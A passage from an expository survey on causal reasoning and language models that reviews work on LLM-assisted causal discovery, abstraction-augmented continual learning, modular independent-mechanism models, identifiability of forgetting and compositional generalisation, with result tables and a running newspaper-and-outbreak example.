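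### Using language models alongside statistical methods

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should play no part in determining whether a causal link exists or which way it points. One of its reasons is that these models factorise text by word order, not by causes. If rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully, a language model still uses "rain" to predict "carefully", even though "rain" adds no relevant information once "wet" is known.

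This argument proves only that the training objective doesn't require a causal factorisation, which is less than they claim. Having access to a word doesn't force a model to rely on it, and probabilities factorised by word order can represent any distribution, including one with the right independences. Their experiments are better evidence, because the models' causal judgements depended on word order, irrelevant detail and how far apart the text mentioned the two events.

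They also object to using a language model's opinion as prior knowledge in a statistical search for the best graph. Many methods give each graph G the score

σ(G; D, λ) = σ(G; D) + σ(G; λ)

where the first term measures how well G fits the data D and the second rewards agreement with the language model's opinions λ. Wu and colleagues point out that the two terms may be on different scales, and that λ usually isn't a proper probability. Adding a log prior to a log-likelihood is normal in Bayesian statistics, so the problem is with the quality of this particular prior.

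That matters for the outbreak table, where the first term is the same for X → Y and Y → X. If a language model is 90% confident that outbreaks cause reports, a prior based on its confidence adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the difference between the scores, and that alone decides the direction. Where the data can distinguish two graphs, the difference in the first term grows with the sample and eventually becomes much larger than 2.2. The language model therefore has the most influence where the data cannot correct it. Its answer may well be right, but the finished graph doesn't show that the arrow came from text.

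Wu and colleagues propose using a language model to guide the search for a causal graph. The model can supply a starting graph, changes to try and ways to remove loops, but they choose the best graph using a score based only on the data. They report that this method found better graphs, and found them faster, than traditional methods or earlier methods based on language models. They also warn that some impressive results in this field came from prompts that contained information about the true graph.

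Zheng and colleagues set stricter limits on their agents, which can look for missing values, explain what each algorithm assumes and help users interpret the results, but must not interfere with the search itself. They note that an agent can change a graph without proposing any arrows, for example by dropping a variable or adjusting a threshold. Their platform, causal-learn+, therefore keeps a separate record of what the agent suggested and what the user approved.

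The disagreement over search matters in practice because the search method determines whether a hint can change the answer. If a program examines every possible graph, a hint affects only how quickly it finishes. But there are 5,984 distinct graphs of six variables even if we ignore which variable is which, so larger problems call for shortcuts. A program that takes shortcuts may stop at a graph that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so its answer can depend on where it starts.

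All of these methods need the text turned into a table first. *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, COAT, in which a language model proposes variables and a statistical method looks for causal links among them. In the town, a model could read ten years of newspapers and record for each week whether there was an outbreak, a fever story or a shortage of other news. CD-NOD needs this kind of table, with dates attached. But if the model tended to infer outbreaks from the alarmed tone of fever stories, it would itself create a link between the outbreak and fever-story columns.

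Li and colleagues' system, MLLM-CD, works with both text and images. It shows a model pairs of examples that differ sharply and prompts it to identify what distinguishes them. For instance, if smaller apples in photographs have lower ratings, the model may propose size as a variable. The system then fills in each example's values for the variables and runs FCI, which is related to PC but allows for hidden common causes.

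When FCI leaves an arrow undetermined, the system prompts the model for a counterfactual value of one variable and generates altered text and images to match. It checks these examples for plausibility and consistency, then adds them to the data. They may settle the direction of the arrow, but they reflect what the model learned about causes in training. If a mechanism has changed since then, the examples will describe the old one, and the statistical test will treat them as new evidence.

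## Training language models to separate stable structure from changing detail

Researchers have tried changing a language model's training or architecture so that it stores lasting patterns separately from details that change. Extracting a causal graph from text, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged.

### When structure protects old knowledge

Experiments on small networks show why this might work. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that give the same outputs but organise the computation differently. Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, which a network can compute with two hidden units:

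y = k( max(0, x) + max(0, −x) )

The weight k sets the slope on both sides of zero, so changing it keeps the function symmetric. A network that learns the function from examples usually has no single weight that does this. It fits the curve piece by piece, and a correction on one side can distort the other side.

Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and then tested them on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less, but only when the slope changed in small steps. A single jump to 0.25 damaged the symmetry, and the advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave.

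They found the same pattern in networks that draw pictures. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Training a Picbreeder network to open and close a skull's mouth left the rest of the face intact, but the same training gradually corrupted the rest of the face in a conventionally trained network. Training the networks to paint an X on one side of the skull damaged both networks.

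Conventionally trained networks can acquire some of this protection. On a butterfly image, an extra loss that rewarded left-right symmetry inside the network cut forgetting by 47%, while rewarding symmetry about the wrong axis made forgetting worse. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks also made forgetting worse. This is a concern for language models because they are so much larger, though spare capacity had helped the bilingual models that Marek and colleagues trained. These results are compatible because extra capacity makes room for a solution that preserves old knowledge but does not guarantee that training will find it.

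### Abstraction-augmented training

In language, the person training the model has to specify the lasting pattern. Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Abstraction as a Memory-Efficient Inductive Bias for Continual Learning* by pairing each training text with an abstract version. For the sentences "Sarah is John's mother" and "Sarah is Jane's mother", the abstract version replaces the three names with placeholders. Texts about families with the same structure then have the same abstract version, apart from differences in wording.

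The model sees a stream of such texts and never returns to an earlier one. For each batch, training has two stages.

1. The model makes one update on a combined loss, L = α·L_abstract + (1 − α)·L_instance. Both terms measure how badly it predicts a text, the first with placeholders and the second with the real names. The usual value of α is 0.5.
2. It makes n − 1 further updates on the original text alone, usually four. Rahmati and colleagues call this local replay. Unlike ordinary replay, it repeats only the current batch, so nothing has to stay in storage.

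The best value of α in the tests was 0.5. Above that, accuracy fell on both seen and unseen facts, possibly because the model overfitted to frequently repeated placeholder texts.

### The argument from gradient variance

Rahmati and colleagues argue that consecutive examples interfere with each other mainly through their names. Write g_r for the part of the gradient that comes from the relations in a text, and g_e for the part that comes from the names. The original text produces g_r + g_e, and the masked text produces only g_r. The gradient of the combined loss is therefore

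α g_r + (1 − α)(g_r + g_e) = g_r + (1 − α) g_e

The names change from one example to the next, so g_e pushes the parameters in inconsistent directions. If the two parts have variances σ_r² and σ_e², the variance of the combined gradient is proportional to

σ_r² + (1 − α)² σ_e²

With α = 0.5, the contribution of the names falls to a quarter. If σ_r² is 1 and σ_e² is 4, for example, the total falls from 5 to 2.

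The formula has no term for covariance between the two parts because the proof assumes that relations and names use separate parameters. This assumption is strong, since a model with such separate parameters would already have much of the structure that the method is supposed to encourage. Sun and colleagues measured an unwanted spread of updates, which suggests that ordinary language models lack this separation.

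The argument also applies only to the first of the five updates on each batch. The other four use the original text at full strength. If the gradients stayed roughly the same across all five updates, the names would keep about 90% of their usual influence.

As evidence, Rahmati and colleagues measured the loss at points on and around the path the weights took during training. The loss varied 17% less with abstraction than without, but was 2.6% higher on average. The lower variation suggests a smoother loss surface, but it does not directly measure how much gradients differ between batches.

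### Results on withheld relations

The Relational Cycle Benchmark tests whether a model can infer facts that a text doesn't state. It contains 1,245 short texts about real people, places and works from the database Wikidata, covering eight subjects from genealogy to sport. Each text states several relations and leaves out one that would complete a loop. In the example of Sarah's family, the missing relation is that John and Jane are siblings. A relation counts as correct if the model gives the right name a probability above a fixed threshold.

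The table shows accuracy at the end of the stream. Replay here means a store of 100 earlier examples, combined with local replay.

| Model | Training | Unseen relations | Seen relations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain fine-tuning | 0.403 | 0.533 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Replay | 0.384 | 0.552 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abstraction | 0.409 | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | Plain fine-tuning | 0.557 | 0.710 | 0.662 |
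| SmolLM-1.7B | Replay | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.691 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | Abstraction | 0.656 | 0.720 | 0.700 |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain over plain fine-tuning was about seven of the 1,245 unseen relations. Replay did worse on unseen relations but kept more of the facts the model had read. On SmolLM, the gain over plain fine-tuning was ten percentage points, but replay also gained eight.

Accuracy depended more on the order of the texts than on the method. Across three random orders, average accuracy on unseen relations was 0.348 (standard deviation 0.039) for plain fine-tuning, 0.365 (0.019) for replay and 0.375 (0.027) for abstraction. With three runs and this much variation, abstraction's lead over replay could easily be due to chance.

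The models also had some of this accuracy before the training. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 0.347 on unseen relations without being trained on any of the texts, presumably because its earlier training data included many of the Wikidata facts. The untrained 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.436, higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored with any of the three methods.

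A correct answer also doesn't always show reasoning. Only 54.6% of the withheld relations follow logically from the others in their text. In one text, a woman appears in the cast of a dance film, and the withheld relation is that she works in dance. This is a sensible guess, but many people in dance films have other professions. An improvement across all the withheld relations could therefore come from better deduction, better guessing or better recall.

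In the clearest result, Rahmati and colleagues tested scrambled abstractions, made by joining masked sentences from different texts while keeping the number of relations the same. Accuracy was 0.390 on unseen relations and 0.476 on seen ones, both below plain fine-tuning. Replacing names with categories such as "city" or "person" did much better than scrambling, but slightly worse than removing the names. So showing the model more text about relations is not enough; the abstract version has to match the example, just as the butterfly network needed the right symmetry.

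### Stories and proverbs

Masking names is an easy form of abstraction because a program can do it. The Narrative Abstraction Benchmark uses a harder form, in which the abstract version of a story is a proverb. One story for "procrastination is the thief of time" describes a son who puts off an oil change and ends up at the roadside with a ruined engine. The model must give a higher probability to an ending that fits the proverb than to a plausible ending that does not.

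The dataset has 250 proverbs with about 25 stories each. People wrote ten of the stories for each proverb, and a language model wrote the rest, along with the wrong endings. Rahmati and colleagues trained on 90% of the stories, with a lower α of 0.15 and one update per batch.

| Training | Stories seen in training | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| Replay | 0.894 | 0.597 |
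| Abstraction | 0.868 | 0.612 |

Guessing would score 0.5. On new stories, abstraction beat plain fine-tuning by about two out of roughly 600, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that proverbs helped. Replay again did best on material the model had already seen.

### What masking cannot find

Masking names exposes relational structure, but it does not identify causes. For example, a sentence might say that the Courier reported fever in a certain town. With the names removed, it still links a newspaper, a report and a fever, but it would read the same whether outbreaks caused reports or reports caused outbreaks. If the text does state a cause, the masked version states it too, so the model learns the cause from the text and not from the masking.

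Someone also has to decide in advance which parts of a text are details. Names are a reasonable choice when new people keep appearing in familiar relations, as when a country elects a new president. But if newspapers stop reporting outbreaks, the relation changes. The abstract loss reinforces relations, so masking could make the old pattern harder to revise. The benchmark does not test this, because its stream adds new facts without making old ones false.

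The method's practical advantage is that it needs no stored examples. This matters if a developer is not allowed to keep old data, but it saves little space, since a hundred short paragraphs take up almost none compared with a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Marek and colleagues had already avoided storage by having a model generate its own replay text, but Rahmati and colleagues did not compare their method with that one. Rahmati and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method. Since Joshi and colleagues found that a better learning rate could remove much of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, differences of half a percentage point may disappear with careful tuning.

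### Independent Causal Language Models

An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* (Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), proposed a change to the architecture. It applied the principle of independent mechanisms by dividing a language model into modules, in the hope that each would learn something the others did not. Each module was a copy of LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, with its own small set of LoRA weights.

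An input passes through the system as follows.

1. A router, which is itself a language model, turns the input into a list of numbers and finds the nearest of several cluster centres.
2. Each centre belongs to one specialised module, and only the module for the nearest centre becomes active.
3. A shared module processes every input, whichever specialised module is active.
4. A final layer combines the internal states of the two active modules and predicts the next word.

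Many large models already use routing, in designs known as mixtures of experts. This routing is mainly meant to save computation, and the experts do not reliably specialise by subject.

To make the shared module learn what is common to all inputs, Gendron and colleagues penalised the mutual information between its final state H_I and the final state H_S of each specialised module:

I(H_I, H_S) = KL( P(H_I, H_S) ‖ P(H_I) P(H_S) )

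This is zero only if the two states are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The penalty is also meant to stop the specialised modules from affecting one another. Although they never run together, an error made with one changes the weights of the shared module, which later changes the errors used to train the next. If the shared and specialised states were independent, this indirect influence would disappear.

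### Out-of-distribution results

Gendron and colleagues used two sets of puzzles. In ACRE, a model infers from a few examples which objects switch on a device. In RAVEN, it completes a sequence of patterns. Both sets come in ordinary language and in symbolic notation, and both have test sets that differ from the training data. The table compares the full system with a single LLaMA2 model given standard fine-tuning on both formats.

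| Change in the test | Format | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full system | Shared module alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE: new combinations of shape and colour | Text | 0.832 | 0.663 | 0.851 |
| | Symbols | 0.881 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| ACRE: more examples that switch on the device | Text | 0.911 | 0.634 | 0.921 |
| | Symbols | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| RAVEN: four figures | Text | 0.673 | 0.703 | 0.634 |
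| | Symbols | 0.743 | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| RAVEN: one figure inside another | Text | 0.673 | 0.515 | 0.554 |
| | Symbols | 0.198 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| Average | | 0.725 | 0.660 | 0.715 |

The paper concludes that the modular design can improve performance on unfamiliar data, but the full system beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of the eight rows, and its average was lower. The shared module alone did better than the full system, though its average was still slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

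Small differences in the table mean little. The scores move in steps of about 0.01, which suggests around a hundred questions per test, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per task. Design details had large effects. On the standard ACRE test in text form, switching to another clustering method raised the full system's score from 0.653 to 0.901.

The results on forgetting are more encouraging. Gendron and colleagues trained the system on ACRE and then on RAVEN. Its accuracy on symbolic ACRE puzzles fell only from 0.950 to 0.901, whereas a single model fine-tuned on the two tasks in turn ended at 0.376. Training on ACRE first also helped with some RAVEN puzzles. On text versions of puzzles with one figure inside another, the system's accuracy was 0.833, compared with 0.515 for a system trained on RAVEN alone.

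On text-based ACRE puzzles, however, accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.089, close to the single model's 0.079. Gendron and colleagues attribute this to the final layer, which kept changing after the specialised modules had stopped changing. They did not compare their method with replay or any other standard remedy for forgetting, so the results show an advantage only over using no remedy.

### How independent the modules were

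The modules' internal states remained correlated, more strongly at test time than in training, even though the estimated mutual information fell below 0.0001 during training, which would suggest near independence. Correlated states cannot be independent, so the estimate must have missed some of the dependence. It relied on small batches of inputs because averaging over every possible text is impossible.

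Another part of the loss worked against independence by rewarding the shared module and the active specialised module for each predicting the right answer. This was meant to keep the model from relying on only one module. When both answer correctly, either answer reveals the other, so the modules' states cannot be independent.

Gendron and colleagues suggest a further reason, that all the modules still relied on general abilities inherited from the same pretrained model. The correlation was present across most layers. Fine-tuning reduced the influence of these abilities but did not replace them.

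The router sent every ACRE puzzle in ordinary language to one module and every symbolic puzzle to the other, even though the rules of the puzzles are the same in both formats. So it did not find causal mechanisms either. In the town with the newspaper, this would be like having one module for printed articles and another for handwritten notes, when the useful division is between how diseases spread and how editors choose stories. Gendron and colleagues say they did not try to represent the true mechanisms of the tasks.

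It is uncertain whether larger models would benefit. Gendron and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised modules helped small language models a lot and larger ones less. Ordinary models may also learn individual mechanisms without a special architecture. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) reports that language models trained on data from known causal models learned the individual mechanisms. They could also handle a shifted distribution if their training included some examples from it. But they did not form an accurate model of the whole system, which suggests that connecting the mechanisms is the harder problem.

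### Forgetting as an identifiability problem

The methods of Rahmati and Gendron do not guarantee that the part they treat as stable is the right one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Catastrophic Interference*, look for conditions under which a learner could identify it. They assume that a few latent variables z generate each observation x through some function, x = g(z), and they compare two models. One has learned only the tasks up to task t, and the other is a single model that has to serve every task. Forgetting is the average, over tasks and examples, of

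log p_t(x) − log p_all(x)

where p_t and p_all are the probabilities that the two models give to the data of task t. If the first model fitted an old task better than the final one does, the difference is positive and something has been lost.

The two models may represent the same example with different latent variables. Li and colleagues prove that the variables the models share are identifiable under five assumptions. The function g must be smooth and invertible in both models, and their latent spaces must overlap. Each space must be connected, the observations must lie in a bounded region, and latent points outside the overlap must not be too far from it. The proof shows that, under these assumptions, each observation comes from only one latent point.

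Text does not fit these assumptions well. Words are discrete, so a smooth function cannot produce them directly. Invertibility would require that the whole situation be recoverable from the text, but "the newspaper reported fever" is compatible with both an outbreak and a false alarm. Even where the theorem applies, it recovers the shared variables only up to an invertible transformation. A learner might represent outbreaks and reports by their sum and difference. These contain the same information, but both would change if a new editor changed only the reports.

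The training method, ICON, fits the two models separately, then adds a KL penalty that draws their latent variables together. On artificial data where all four tasks shared half of the latent variables, the penalty reduced the final model's reconstruction error by 35%.

Li and colleagues also tested ICON on two collections of photographs, each divided into ten tasks of ten classes. Average accuracy was 88.9% on ImageNet-100 and 87.1% on CIFAR-100, about one percentage point above the best earlier method on each. Without the KL penalty, accuracy was 74.9% and 75.9% respectively, lower than all six earlier methods. ICON therefore needs the penalty to perform well, but this does not show that it works by identifying the right variables. Like other forms of regularisation, the penalty could reduce forgetting whatever the latent variables represent.

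ICON still used replay, keeping 1,000 or 2,000 old images in memory. It also used the class names from all ten tasks, but a model learning from the news has no equivalent list because nobody can name next year's topics.

Ten tasks is also a short stream. *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2025) introduces an image benchmark that can supply new tasks indefinitely, and finds that all major types of continual-learning method deteriorate if the stream is long enough. The forgetting test of Independent Causal Language Models used only two tasks, and abstraction-augmented training has not yet been tested on a stream in which old facts become false.

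## Recombining known parts under a new distribution

Even if a language model stored its knowledge in separate modules, it would still have to combine them correctly in cases absent from its training data. Suppose a model is trained on flood reports from two newspapers, the Courier and the Herald, but on fever reports only from the Courier. If fever then breaks out in the Herald's town and the Herald reports it, the model has to handle a new combination of a familiar topic and a familiar newspaper.

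### New combinations as a distribution shift

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, call this a compositional shift. Let z be a combination of attributes, such as a topic and a newspaper, and let x be the input that goes with it. If p is the training distribution and q is the new one, a compositional shift means that

p(x|z) = q(x|z) for every combination z of familiar attributes, and
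q(z) > 0 for some z with p(z) = 0

The first line requires the process that turns attributes into inputs to stay the same. Under the second, some combinations of attributes had zero probability in training. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly will give those combinations zero probability in the new data too.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) describes compositional shift, the recombination of known parts, as an intervention on the joint distribution of the inputs, which makes it a form of covariate shift. If one mechanism determines what happens in a town and another determines which newspaper covers it, a new combination such as a fever reported in the Herald amounts to do(topic = fever, newspaper = Herald).

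However, the principle of independent mechanisms is not enough to predict the article. Topic and newspaper are both direct causes of the text, so a single mechanism, P(text | topic, newspaper), covers every combination. The principle implies that this mechanism has not changed, but the training data included no Herald article about a fever. Predicting one requires a further assumption about how the two causes act together.

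A composition also need not be causal. Turning a statement into the passive and then into a question combines two operations, but neither describes a cause in the world. Evidence that a model can combine such operations is therefore only indirect evidence that it can combine causal mechanisms.

### A table of additive effects

The simplest assumption is that the effects add. Suppose the average length of an article is a topic effect plus a newspaper effect, with ten topics and ten newspapers. The average lengths for all 100 combinations then depend on 20 numbers. Adding a constant to every topic effect and subtracting it from every newspaper effect leaves the lengths unchanged, so only 19 of those numbers are free. The average lengths for 19 well-chosen combinations therefore determine all 100.

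One good choice is the whole first row and the whole first column. Writing L(i, j) for the length of an article on topic i in newspaper j, every other cell follows from

L(i, j) = L(i, 1) + L(1, j) − L(1, 1)

If the Courier gives floods 10 lines and fevers 14, and the Herald gives floods 16, then the Herald should give fevers 14 + 16 − 10 = 20 lines.

The choice of cells matters more than their number. The training data can be drawn as a graph with a point for each topic and each newspaper, and a line between a topic and a newspaper for each cell in the data. The data determine the whole table if the lines connect all 20 points, which takes at least 19 lines. If the data instead cover every combination of the first nine topics and first nine newspapers, plus the tenth topic in the tenth newspaper, they include 82 cells and every topic and newspaper, but no line connects the tenth topic or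 newspaper to the other 18 points. The remaining 18 cells are then determined only up to a single unknown constant.

Mahajan and colleagues prove a similar result for whole distributions. They assume that

p(x|z) = (1/Z(z)) exp( −Σᵢ Eᵢ(x, zᵢ) )

where each attribute zᵢ has its own "energy" function Eᵢ, and Z(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is much more flexible than the table because the energies can be almost any functions of the input. A model of this form that matches the distribution for every combination in training also matches it for certain new ones, which make up the "discrete affine hull" of the training combinations. These are the combinations that one can write as weighted sums of the training ones, with weights that may be negative but must add up to one. For photographs of birds,

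waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

This is the calculation that gave the Herald 20 lines. They also show that generalisation beyond the hull is impossible without further assumptions.

Their practical method trains a classifier with this additive form, then adjusts it for the combinations expected in the new data. On benchmark datasets, it was more robust than earlier methods for related shifts. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) reports a related result for networks that generate images, and its experiments confirmed that additivity was crucial. Neither result applies directly to language models. Mahajan and colleagues' theorem assumes continuous inputs, whereas text is discrete, and nobody has established that topics and newspapers contribute separate energies to an article.

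### When the parts interact

Suppose the Herald once lost a lawsuit over a fever story and now keeps its fever articles 8 lines shorter than it otherwise would. The true length is then 12 lines, not the additive prediction of 20. The other cells in the table contain no evidence of the lawsuit.

A single interaction can do more damage if it affects one of the 19 cells in the training data, because the predictions for other cells depend on that cell.

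| Cell with the interaction | Number of wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Any cell outside the training data | 1 |
| A cell in the first row or column, except the corner | 9 |
| The corner cell, where the first row and column meet | 81 |

In all three cases the model fits its training data perfectly, because 19 free parameters can fit any values in those 19 cells. A twentieth cell would provide a check only on itself and the three cells that predict it. Allowing every possible interaction adds 9 × 9 = 81 parameters, for a total of 100, and the model can then learn the table only by training on all 100 cells.

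A causal graph would not solve this problem, because it would show arrows from topic and newspaper to length whether or not the two effects interact.

### A condition for guaranteed generalisation

Many tasks apply operations in sequence instead of adding effects. For these, Li looks for a condition under which answering every training example correctly guarantees correct answers on new combinations. His smallest example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The hidden value z is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and the answer y is 1 if z and x₃ differ. Training covers six of the eight possible combinations and leaves out 100 and 110.

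The condition has three parts:

1. The network's structure must match the task. One component computes a value h from x₁ and x₂, and a second computes the answer from h and x₃.
2. The value h must be unambiguous, so that it never stands for both z = 0 and z = 1.
3. The value h must be minimal, with no more distinct values in training than z has, which here means two.

Without the third part, a network could give h a different value for each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ and still fit the training data. The second component would then never have received the value for (1, 0) together with x₃ = 0 during training, so the training data would not determine its output for 100. If h has only two values, (1, 0) and (0, 1) share one, so the second component receives the same input for 100 as it did for the training example 010.

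The second part depends on the training data. Without the examples 001 and 011, a network could fit the other four by setting h equal to x₂ and would then get both test cases wrong.

In 25 runs, a network that met the whole condition answered every test case correctly. An ordinary network scored zero, as did networks that broke any one part of the condition.

Li proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient, and checked the proof in Lean 4, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The proof of sufficiency follows the computation from the inputs to the answer. At each step, if a component's inputs match some it received in training, its output also matches. Both parts of the proof assume that the components are deterministic, that the sets of examples are finite and that the model already handles familiar inputs reliably.

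The proof of necessity needs two more assumptions. The model must get every training example right, and each component must have received in training every input it will receive in the test, unless some equivalent constraint applies. The second assumption rules out models that happen to generalise without a guarantee, which is why Li's theorem concerns "provable" generalisation. The newspaper table relies on an equivalent constraint. Its last step adds pairs of effects that may never have occurred together, which is safe only because we assumed in advance that the step is addition.

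Someone therefore has to know the structure of the task, and Li argues that this is unavoidable. Knowing the structure is realistic for a calculation but much less so for news, where nobody has a list of the components. The condition also assumes that the components stay the same, so it offers no guarantee once a mechanism has changed.

### Artificial languages and new functions

Much of the early evidence came from artificial languages. In SCAN, a test from 2018, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Standard networks were almost perfect on familiar kinds of command but did badly on new combinations, and they had similar trouble with COGS, a 2020 test of sentence meaning. Researchers trained these networks from scratch on small datasets, and later designs improved the results. For example, *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts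 with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that operates on tree structures and generalised across a wider range of shifts than its competitors. These experiments provide little evidence about what a large pretrained model can do.

Results have also varied across benchmarks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trace much of the variation to whether a new sequence of operations computes a new function. For example, keeping only the vowels in a string and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting first and then keeping the vowels, so a model trained on one order could pass a test on the other without combining anything.

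They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of six string operations such as sorting, filtering and finding the most frequent letter. "Direct" models learned only from final outputs, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the intermediate ones. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings. The measure of overlap between training and test is

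δ = (test sequences equivalent to some training sequence) / (all test sequences)

The accuracy of direct models depended strongly on δ and dropped to almost zero when δ was zero. Many earlier successes of such models may therefore have come from equivalent sequences. Both kinds of model also did worse the more the positions and neighbours of each operation differed between training and test.

The effect also appears in larger networks. When Pruthi and colleagues added equivalent programs to the fine-tuning data of Llama 3 8B, the model became significantly better at predicting code output in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. But researchers rarely know which combinations a pretrained model's original training data contained, so a correct answer may come from either recombination or memory.

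### Combining transformations of sentences

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by training a model on labelled transformations of English sentences. One transformation turns "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist", and another turns statements into questions. Their dataset has 22,981 sentence pairs, of which 19,100 involve one of ten single transformations and 3,881 involve two in a row.

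Chen and colleagues first studied how structure develops in Pythia-410M, a small language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The distance between its internal representations of a sentence and the transformed version grew during training, rising sharply around step 64,000. They link this growth to better performance on reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence that one depends on the other, since many abilities improve during training.

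They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA and tested it on pairs of transformations it had learned separately but never together. One version's training examples included the intermediate sentence, while the other's had only the first and last sentences. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Test | Trained with intermediate sentences | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
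| Single transformations | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Familiar pairs, intermediate sentence provided | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| New pairs, intermediate sentence provided | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| Familiar pairs, no intermediate sentence | 0% | 0% |
| New pairs, no intermediate sentence | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are hard to interpret because the model failed even on familiar pairs. When trained with intermediate sentences, the model scored 87% on familiar pairs and 46% on new ones by a looser measure, which accepts answers that share most of their words with the right one.

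The third row is more informative. Once the model has the intermediate sentence, only one familiar transformation remains, and the model almost always gets single transformations right. Its failure may therefore come largely from the unfamiliar combined label in the prompt. A simple classifier could also tell the transformations apart almost perfectly from the model's internal activations, so the model had learned the individual transformations well but not how to combine them.

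The dataset had only eight kinds of pair to learn from, and the experiment used a fairly small model from 2024. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning on small amounts of data and note that larger models may behave differently.

### Training on parts or on whole tasks

More training on separate parts may not be enough to fix this. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences of them. A single-operation task might be to insert a number into a list, while a composed task might be to insert a number, delete another, insert a third and give the final list.

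The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the tasks covered five data structures, from simple lists to search trees. Both copies trained for 30 steps, with 128 problems per step and five attempts per problem, and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

They compared three kinds of composition:

- repeating one operation
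- switching between insertion and deletion
- building a tree whose branches the model must work out separately and then merge

Training on single operations usually improved those operations but did little for composed tasks. Training on composed tasks greatly improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved single operations too. The gap was largest for branching trees, where every model was almost perfect on the separate operations, but the one trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on switching between operations.

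Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but each composed problem contains several operations. The copy trained on composed tasks therefore got more practice with the individual operations, which may explain part of its advantage. The extra practice is less likely to explain the result for branching trees, where the other copy had already mastered those operations.

He and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If ε is the error rate on single operations, the probability of failing a task with T operations is at most

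C_T × ε

where C_T measures how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise during the whole task. It is never less than T. With an error rate of 1% and 30 operations, the best possible guarantee is therefore a failure rate of at most 30%. The guarantee weakens if the task often leads to situations that are rare in training. In branching tasks it can disappear altogether, because the model sometimes has to choose which of several operations to do next, a choice that never comes up in single-operation training.

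The reverse direction is easier. A model that makes a mistake in the first operation usually fails the whole task, so a model that rarely fails whole tasks also rarely makes that mistake.

### How far composed training transfers

Composed training also helped when the structure changed. In one test, the model had to build a graph by linking two numbers if they differed by more than a threshold. He and colleagues trained it with a threshold of 30 and tested it with 10, which gives many more links, and with 50, which gives fewer. In another test, they changed how lopsided the search trees were. The trained model beat the original in every case, though by less on sparse graphs and lopsided trees.

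These shifts changed the arrangement of the data but left the operations the same. When a task required a new skill, such as placing points in two dimensions instead of one or extracting the problem from a story about hospital appointments, composed training helped only modestly. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks helped much more.

A small experiment on calling software tools found the same asymmetry. One copy of the model was trained on 300 requests that needed a single call, and the other on 300 that needed several. Only the copy trained on requests needing several calls did well on both kinds.

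Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did well on problems of familiar lengths but much worse on longer ones, while reinforcement learning held up better. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) suggests this may be because supervised training rewards each token separately, whereas a reward for the final answer depends on whether the whole sequence is right.

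### Combining causal effects

None of these experiments tested whether a model can combine causes. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, did so with a quantity called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that Y would happen if X did and would not happen if X did not. If X never prevents Y, and no hidden common cause interferes, it equals

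P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))

In some graphs these probabilities multiply. Suppose outbreaks cause reports and reports cause rushes at the pharmacy, and that an outbreak never prevents a report and a report never prevents a rush. Each step then has a probability of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the whole chain should have 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Rushes occur in 82% of weeks with an outbreak and 18% of weeks without one, so the direct calculation also gives 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

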